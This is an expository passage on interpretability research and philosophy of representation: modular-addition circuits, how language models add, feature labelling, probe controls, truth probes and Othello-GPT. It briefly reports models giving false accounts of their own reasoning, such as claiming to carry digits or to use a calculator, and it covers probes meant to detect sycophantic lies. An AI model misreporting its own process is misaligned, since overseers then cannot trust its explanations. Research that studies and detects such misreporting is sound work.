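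*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks that both add perfectly modulo 59 but seem to do it differently. One was a standard transformer, which uses attention to move information between tokens and adjusts that attention to suit the input. The other had its attention fixed. The standard network appeared to use the method just described, which the paper calls the clock. It calls the other network's method the pizza, because it works inside the circle instead of on the rim.

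The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, or one o'clock. A network can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

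The two methods give different scores to the right answer. The clock method gives it a score of 1 whether the inputs are 6 and 7 or 10 and 3. The pizza method multiplies the score by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself and carries no information about the answer. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores, so a pizza network has to combine several circles.

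The intermediate states therefore carry different information. In the clock, all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, and it would be natural to label the state "the sum". The pizza's midpoint also depends on how far apart the two inputs were, so the same label would leave something out. Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the networks apart:

| | Fixed attention (pizza) | Standard attention (clock) |
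|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output scores respond to small changes in the internal codes for the two inputs. It is high for the pizza method, which averages the two codes, and lower for the clock method, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs of inputs separated by the same distance. A low value means distance largely determines the score, as expected with the pizza method.

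Anyone who can see the output scores can calculate the second measure without examining the network's internals. The two networks therefore give the same answers but favour them to different degrees. This weakens the example somewhat if behaviour includes the output scores, but not if it includes only the top answer, because a user would then see no difference between the networks.

### Later work on modular addition

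McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza both carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows down the possible answers, though less exactly, and together the circles single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

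In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made a more direct challenge by examining Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after the attention step formed a filled disc, as the pizza method predicts. After studying hundreds of other networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

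However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a clearer example of different representations behind the same answers. When they gave a simpler network the two inputs side by side instead of adding them together, it kept the two positions on the circle separate, and its states formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. On the disc, 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 land on the same point, but on the torus they land on different ones. A probe could recover which number came first from the torus states but not from the disc states, although the networks learn the same sums. The researchers stress what the networks share, since flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. This supports their view that the networks share an algorithm at some level of description, even though the states carry different information.

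Periodic structure of this kind is common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" of networks that learn modular addition. That may overstate how common circles are, since only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged their numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves.

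Networks can also appear to differ because of how researchers analyse them. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use a messier method than those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the multiplication networks turn multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the same circles appear as in the addition networks.

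### How language models add

Language models learn ordinary addition from general text, and researchers have given several accounts of how they do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the models represent a number a by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

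The first term puts the numbers along a line, and the others wrap them around circles. With a single circle, the result would be a helix, shaped like a spring. On their account, the models combine the helices for the two inputs into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity on that number with their helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's actual activity and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve. This is good evidence that the model uses something close to the helix. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

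Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied the same three models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". On this view, many neurons each apply a simple rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits, and their combined effect produces the answer. They classify one neuron, which promotes "5", "05" and "005", under two rules, one for that pattern of digits and one for results from 4 to 6.

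In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, including one that estimates the total and another that works out its last digit. A review of the paper mentions a feature that becomes active for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5. The evidence comes from a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

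Despite their different names, these accounts all describe a model that works out several partial facts about the answer at once and combines them. In none of them does it add the digits column by column and carry, as children learn to do at school. In the helix account, a circle with T = 10 gives the last digit and the straight part of the helix gives the approximate size, much like Claude's two paths or the neurons that respond to digit patterns and ranges. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 using circles for the remainders, then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's causal test used activity many times stronger than normal, and the company calls its account incomplete.

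The two accounts disagree mainly over whether the model ever has a state that represents the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it does, and that later layers use it. If the bag-of-heuristics account is right, there may be no such state, and the sum may be present only tacitly, in the way many separate rules combine. Both accounts can predict the same answers, so researchers have to look inside the models to settle the dispute.

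### What a model says about its own working

Asking a model how it reached an answer may not reveal the method it used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but they had found it using a different method. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding while learning to predict text. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research, describes a harder problem on which the model wrote that it was using a calculator when it had guessed.

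A model's account of how it reached an answer is also behaviour, produced by its own internal process, so we can't assume that the account is accurate. In the experiment by Barman and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote out steps that did not lead to the answer it gave.

### What behaviour can rule out

Behaviour still rules out many accounts of how a network works internally. Nanda and colleagues' network succeeded on pairs it had not been trained on, so it must have learned something more general than a list of its training pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, so a single circle cannot fully explain a network that gets them all right. If Claude worked out only the last digit, nothing would lead it to answer 95 rather than 85.

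Mistakes are useful evidence too. GPT-J gets about a fifth of sums up to 99 + 99 wrong and does worse on larger numbers, so any account on which it carries digits flawlessly must be false, even if it fits every sum the model gets right. But when two accounts predict the same answers, scores and mistakes for every input, we cannot tell from behaviour which is correct, just as we could not tell from a speaker's answers whether they meant plus or one of the most carefully defined versions of quus.

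## What makes a feature active

When two accounts of a network predict the same outputs, researchers have to look inside it to choose between them, and they usually start with what activates a feature. Informational theories of content hold that these causes determine what the feature represents, because a state represents what it reliably carries information about. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age.

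### Carrying information

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed a theory of this kind in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition. Provided that certain background conditions hold, a state r carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | r) = 1

The left-hand side is the probability that p is true, given that the state has occurred. Few states in brains or networks are so reliable, and some philosophers require only that the state make p more likely, so that P(p | r) > P(p). Others measure how closely two things go together. If F records whether a feature is active and Z whether some property is present, their mutual information is

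I(F; Z) = Σ P(f, z) · log₂ [P(f, z) / (P(f) · P(z))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of the feature being active or inactive and the property being present or absent. It is zero bits if the feature's activity gives no information about the property, and it grows as the activity predicts the property better.

On Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that p only when p is true. If a state represented whatever information it carried, it could never misrepresent. So Dretske based what a state represents on the information it carried at the end of a learning period, an early version of the view that training history identifies errors.

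Interpretability researchers apply the informational idea when they label a feature from the inputs that activate it most. They have largely automated the work, because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. In *C²R* (2026), for example, one language model read 15 text samples for each feature and wrote a description, and another used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on 15 new samples. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score for such predictions as

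score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here M is the number of test passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active on passage m and 0 if it isn't, and ŷₘ is the prediction. The bracket equals 1 when yₘ and ŷₘ match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of correct predictions.

Someone training a probe starts with a property, such as being a plural noun, and looks for activity in the model that carries information about it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as estimating the mutual information between the property and the model's activations.

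### One hundred passages about a bridge

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 passages, of which 100 are about the Golden Gate Bridge and the other 900 aren't about bridges. One feature is active only on those 100. When the feature is active, the probability that the passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge is 1, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" gets a perfect score. The label "bridge" would also get a perfect score, because the sample has no passages about other bridges.

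She therefore adds 20 passages about the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate. The feature is active on 12 of them, so it responds to more than the Golden Gate. It might still represent the Golden Gate, in which case those 12 activations are errors. Or it might represent something broad enough to cover both bridges, in which case all 112 activations are correct and the errors are the 8 Lisbon passages on which it was inactive.

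| Candidate content | Share of activations that fit it | Share of its passages that activate the feature | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 89% | 100% | 0.41 bits |
| Either bridge | 100% | 93% | 0.46 bits |

Only the broader content meets Dretske's condition, and mutual information supports it too. The philosopher Robert Rupert's theory supports the narrower content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, Rupert holds that a mental term refers to the kind of thing that is most efficient at triggering it. The Golden Gate triggers the feature every time and the Lisbon bridge only 60 per cent of the time, so the content would be the Golden Gate and the 12 activations would be errors. (Rupert meant his theory for natural kinds, such as dogs or gold, so applying it to bridges is a stretch.) Two theories that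 rely on the same sort of fact can therefore assign different contents to a feature from the same data.

Which content mutual information favours also depends on how often the feature makes mistakes, if it makes mistakes at all. If it had been active on only 3 of the Lisbon passages, the narrower content would have scored 0.44 bits and the broader one 0.40. This measure therefore counts activations outside the narrower content as mistakes only when they are rare, and includes them in the content when they are common. Theories based on dispositions face the same difficulty with the speaker who never carried.

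If further tests showed that the feature did not activate for grey suspension bridges or red bridges of other designs, the researcher could rule out "bridge" but would still have to choose between "red suspension bridge" and "Golden Gate Bridge plus some errors". The 12 activations could also be neither errors nor signs of a broader content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warn against equating this problem with the problem of false belief. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs without her mistaking the question for a dog. Similarly, a passage about Lisbon might activate a Golden Gate feature because writers often compare the two bridges.

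### Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem in the 1980s. If someone mistakes a fox for a dog on a dark night, the problem is to explain why her mental state means "dog" and not "dog or fox".

Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct responses in a way that correct responses do not depend on errors. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would go on as before. On his asymmetric-dependence theory, a state means X if it meets three conditions:

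- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and the dependence does not also run the other way.
- The dependence holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the links arose.

The last condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivating doesn't mean food.

On Fodor's theory, the 12 activations in the invented example are errors if passages about Lisbon activate the feature only because passages about the Golden Gate do. If both kinds of passage activate it because they describe red suspension bridges, its content is broader. A researcher could try to test this by editing the network so that Golden Gate passages no longer activate the feature, then checking whether the Lisbon passages still do. But the result would depend on the edit. Removing the feature's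 response to the words "Golden Gate" might leave the Lisbon activations intact, while removing its response to red towers and cables might eliminate both. Fodor's conditions provide no basis for choosing between these edits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes further objections, several of which are worse for networks than for brains. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a microelectrode could produce the brain state for "dog" whether or not dogs could, so almost no brain state would satisfy the second condition. This worry is mostly hypothetical for brains, but researchers routinely switch on a network's features directly, as Templeton and colleagues did with their bridge feature. A defender could count only causes that act through the model's ordinary input, but would have to justify that restriction without mentioning content.

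Another objection is that Fodor's conditions can make a state represent a step between the object and the state instead of the object. A dog causes the state by way of a pattern of light on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing the state, the dog would stop causing it too, but if dogs came to look different, the old pattern would still cause it. By Fodor's conditions, the state then means the pattern on the retina. The Golden Gate Bridge affects a language model only through tokens, so by the same reasoning the model's feature for the bridge would represent certain strings of text. The feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to Chinese, Russian and pictures, and none of these routes depends on the others. Their independence seems to avoid this result, but it leaves no single basic law for the rest to depend on, so the theory assigns the feature no content.

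The theory also cannot distinguish between things that have the same effects. Before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, either mineral could cause a thought of jade only if the other could too, so the dependence was mutual.

Some critics suspect that Fodor's theory presupposes meaning. Thinking of a dog is an event in the brain, and it is hard to see why foxes could cause that event only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the state means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs, but Fodor cannot use it because he wants the dependence to explain the meaning. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that he cannot confine the discussion to imaginary cases in which his conditions hold. Fodor's theory describes how errors ought to relate to correct responses, but researchers cannot use it to find the errors without first settling what the feature represents.

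### Labels that fit the examples

In practice, labels drawn from activating examples often fail well before these philosophical difficulties arise. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia reported events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. A label based on any one of these datasets would have been clear but wrong for the other two.

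The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons and 14 per cent of random selections, but also for 82 per cent of random directions in the activation space. A shared pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained that BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end change with the dataset. They recommended testing every label on several datasets.

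Labelling methods have since improved. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws examples from the whole range of a feature's activity, not just the top. It tests each description on passages where the feature is active, random passages where it is inactive, and "harder negatives", where it is inactive but a similar feature is active. In the bridge example, harder negatives would include passages about other bridges. The judges have improved too, and in *C²R* the language model judging the labels agreed with human judges 97.3 per cent of the time.

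However, agreement between judges does not make a high score meaningful. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Their features scored about as well as features from trained transformers. An untrained network still responds differently to different words, and a label can describe those responses accurately. But the network has learned nothing, so its features carry information without representing in the sense that interests researchers.

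In his own study, McCann examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project, and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers. More than 82 per cent of the features shared their label with at least one other. Picking one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the label provides 6.65 of them on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

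Two features can have the same content, as synonyms do, so a shared label is not necessarily a mistake. But many of these labels seem too coarse. The experts wrote in their notes that particular "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, or that they predicted the word "are". The collection somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of its features concern the same area of grammar. McCann proposes scoring a label by how well it helps a judge distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. He has not yet tested the method on automatic labels.

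Labels can also be too broad. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature activates instead. For example, a "bridge" feature might not activate on drawbridges because a separate "drawbridge" feature does. Tests that examine one feature at a time tend to miss this because the feature seems to have a single clear meaning.

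### Control tasks for probes

A probe's accuracy is easier to measure than the quality of a label, but it can be just as misleading. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that if a probe given only a system's activations nearly always detects whether a cat is present, those activations probably represent the cat. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes can identify the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

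A powerful probe can do much of the computation itself. An early layer's activations may preserve nearly everything about the input, so a large enough probe could work out from them almost anything that could be worked out from the text. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommended the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. They were right about the estimate, but mutual information is a poor guide to what a network represents because it includes whatever such a probe could work out.

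John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) designed control tasks to find out how much of a probe's success is its own. To test a probe for parts of speech, for instance, they would give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. Nothing in the network could correspond to them, so the probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined

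selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a complex probe got 97 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control, its selectivity would be 5 points, and much of its accuracy could have come from memorising. A simpler probe that got 95 and 70 would have a selectivity of 25 points and be better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, tended to be more selective than non-linear ones. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

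Later researchers proposed other controls, which Belinkov reviews. Pimentel and colleagues compared the information in the activations with the information left after applying a function to them. This criterion is almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

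Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy instead trained networks only on examples that had the same value of some property, so that the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations. So even when a probe isn't merely memorising, its success doesn't show that the network had any use for the property.

### Probes for truth

A probe that detected whether a model takes a statement to be true could serve as a lie detector. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes on statements about topics including animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30b and got similar results. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. If they had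 found a representation of truth, they should also have worked on negated sentences, but on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time.

A probe that had found nothing would have got about half the answers right, so a score below 50 per cent is informative. A probe that ignored "not" would have misclassified nearly every negated statement whose original it had classified correctly, and so would have scored about 18 per cent. The actual probes did better than that but worse than a probe that tracked truth. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised the score only to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

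They list many properties that might play this part, such as being true and free of negation, being commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. Researchers can exclude some of these with better examples, such as popular misconceptions, which separate truth from common belief. But the examples need reliable labels, which tend to be available only for statements that are easy to check and widely accepted. The training data labelled as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true.

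Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, gives a probe pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. Writing p for the probe's output, training minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term of the loss rewards a probe for giving the two statements probabilities that add up to 1, and the second keeps it from outputting 0.5 for everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on simple sentences, the loss was low but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe was mostly detecting the word "not", as its average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one.

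Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no coherence test could isolate truth, because the probability of any property and the probability of its absence add up to 1. This reason isn't quite sufficient, because the method compares a sentence with its negation. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, neither the sentence nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", so enough such sentences would rule out that property as an alternative to truth. But "most people believe it" would pass the test wherever most people have an opinion, so the conclusion still holds.

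Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle always predicts the stock market wrongly. She can forecast well by reversing everything he says, but he doesn't believe those forecasts. They therefore endorse three conditions proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: a pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can misrepresent. Similarly, Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system can believe a claim, suppose it for the sake of argument or pursue it as a goal, and we can't tell which just from knowing which concepts are active.

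### Truth directions in recent models

Later studies used newer models and harder tests. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, but cautioned that the probes may not be measuring truth. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) questioned sorting every statement into true or false, and trained a probe with more than two classes. In their comparison, ordinary two-class probes transferred poorly to new data, and only their own probe found directions that were accurate, transferred well and affected the model's output.

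In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced the negation problem through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. From the middle layers on, it did well on both kinds.

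In the early layers, the direction may represent truth but get it wrong whenever a sentence contains "not", or it may represent something simpler, such as whether the city and the country belong together, and get that right every time. The second reading is more plausible because it explains why the supposed errors are so regular. Mutual information would not reveal the reversal, because a probe that always ranks negated statements backwards carries as much information about their truth as one that always ranks them correctly.

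The success in the middle layers rules out the simpler reading there, but it may not explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, since they used layers near the end of their model. The direction in Llama still has limits. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, and its AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations carried information about the truth of the harder claims, but along a different direction. The study covered only fairly small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

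In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which is hard to explain if each probe had learned only a quirk of its own training examples. But the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user.

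The probes did no better when the prompt began "Pretend you're a dishonest person". In this test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should have ranked the statements backwards and scored near 0, while one that tracked compliance with the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither, though the unusual prompt may have changed the activations in other ways.

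When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets, it did well on every one. They conclude that the model has truth directions of varying generality, and that earlier probes had failed to find the most general. Their hypothesis reconciles many of the conflicting results, but a probe that does well on every dataset need not have found a single representation of truth. As they suggest, it may combine several narrower directions, and its content would then be a disjunction, such as "factually true or honest towards a user". In a smaller Llama model, pushing activity along most of the narrower directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. The model may therefore make little use of the direction that best predicts truth.

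## What changes when a feature is altered

Many philosophers would deny that a direction represents truth for a model that makes little use of it, because they think what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that a state's content must be "a function of its function in the system".

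Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give an example of an error that measuring information would miss. Someone puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image entering their eyes, and at first they reach left for things on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the positions of objects as anyone else's, since each position still produces its own state. We can find the mistake only by looking at how the person uses those states.

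Baker and colleagues also separate several things people mean by calling a state useful. A rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help it find food. The signals leaving the retina carry helpful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before it can act on that information. A state could also carry helpful information in a convenient format and still have no effect on the animal's behaviour. Probes can test for information and, to some extent, for format. To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see what happens.

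### Criteria for use

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns her three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into experiments. She treats them as building blocks for a theory and not as a full definition. For information, a researcher trains a probe and checks that it works on new inputs. For use, she alters the activity so that it says less about the property. If h is the activity, a(h) is the altered activity and g(h) is the set of probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of the property, the change must satisfy

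H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so the condition has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the way one would expect, the model was using the information.

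When a researcher alters a feature, it matters whether the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular and the probabilities become 50 and 50, she has evidence that the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the output has changed, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

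A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activity and seeing whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects the cause is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activity until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activity misrepresented the word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes a similar argument about a small network that compares faces. If an internal state marks two different expressions as the same and the network then gives the wrong label, the misrepresentation helps explain the error.

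This gives the idea of an internal error an experimental meaning, but it doesn't determine what the activity represents. The researcher decides in advance which property to test and what counts as doing the task well. Harding says that her criteria do little to make content determinate. If two properties are so closely connected that nobody can alter the information about one without altering that about the other, she accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activity represents.

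In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) holds that a state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen.

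In Yetman's example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Its owner uses the streets on the map to find her way around and does nothing that depends on the ink, so for her it represents only the streets. If she could use it only to mop up spilt milk, it wouldn't represent the streets either. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to a single task, because a map that helps someone get from the station to a shopping centre should help to explain her other journeys too.

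He leaves out misrepresentation because he thinks a representation can be accurate without leading to success, and can lead to success without being accurate. Someone who always lines up an accurate map backwards will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. He adds that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

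The two map examples show that an accurate representation doesn't guarantee success and that an inaccurate one doesn't guarantee failure. They don't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The highway map is a case of misrepresentation, which we recognise because we already know what the map is meant to show. Leaving out the criterion does little harm to Yetman's argument, which is about whether language models have representations at all, and he says he is neutral on what they represent. The omission matters more for choosing labels, because a feature active on both coffee and coffins might meet his four conditions for "coffee or coffins" as easily as for "coffee", as long as the model's behaviour with both kinds of text depended on it.

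### Necessity and sufficiency

The effect of an intervention is the difference it makes to an output when everything else stays the same:

effect = output with the change − output without the change

The output can be anything measurable, such as the score of a particular word. Experimenters can run the same input through the same weights twice, once with the feature altered, so any difference in the output must come from the change. Experiments on people usually have to compare different individuals or different occasions.

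Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for an output, and adding it where it was absent tests whether it is sufficient. A feature can be necessary without being sufficient, as when a model names a city only if two features are both active, or sufficient without being necessary, as when either feature alone is enough.

Negative results are hard to interpret when two causes are each enough to produce the same effect. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease just as lightning strikes it. Preventing only one of these would not have saved the house, but both were causes. Neural networks often have this kind of redundancy, so a feature may have played a role even if removing it changes nothing. Researchers can rerun the network without each suspected cause in turn, and then without all of them, but they have to know which causes to suspect.

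A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because one pattern of activity can carry several kinds of information. If a researcher removes what she takes to be information about parts of speech and the model gets worse only at telling dogs from horses, then the model uses what she removed, but not for grammar.

### Editing an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of whether a network uses what a probe finds. They created Othello-GPT, a small transformer, for the test. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

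Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of the squares played, such as F4 or D6, and trained the network to predict the next legal move. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Once it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. They also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

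They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent of squares when it used the activations of an untrained network, so most of the success depended on what the network had learned. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer.

To see whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the board that the probe found. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on E6 and the researchers want a black one. They calculated which small change to the activity would do most to bring the probe's report closer to the board they wanted, made that change, and repeated the process:

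x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activity, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use earlier activity that still reflects the original board. The researchers therefore edited a series of layers and got the best results by starting at the fourth.

Changing the colour of one disc makes some moves illegal and others legal. The network had still received the original list of moves, so its predictions should have suited the original board if it used that list alone, and the edited board if it used the represented board. For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its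 predictions without the edit were judged by the edited boards.

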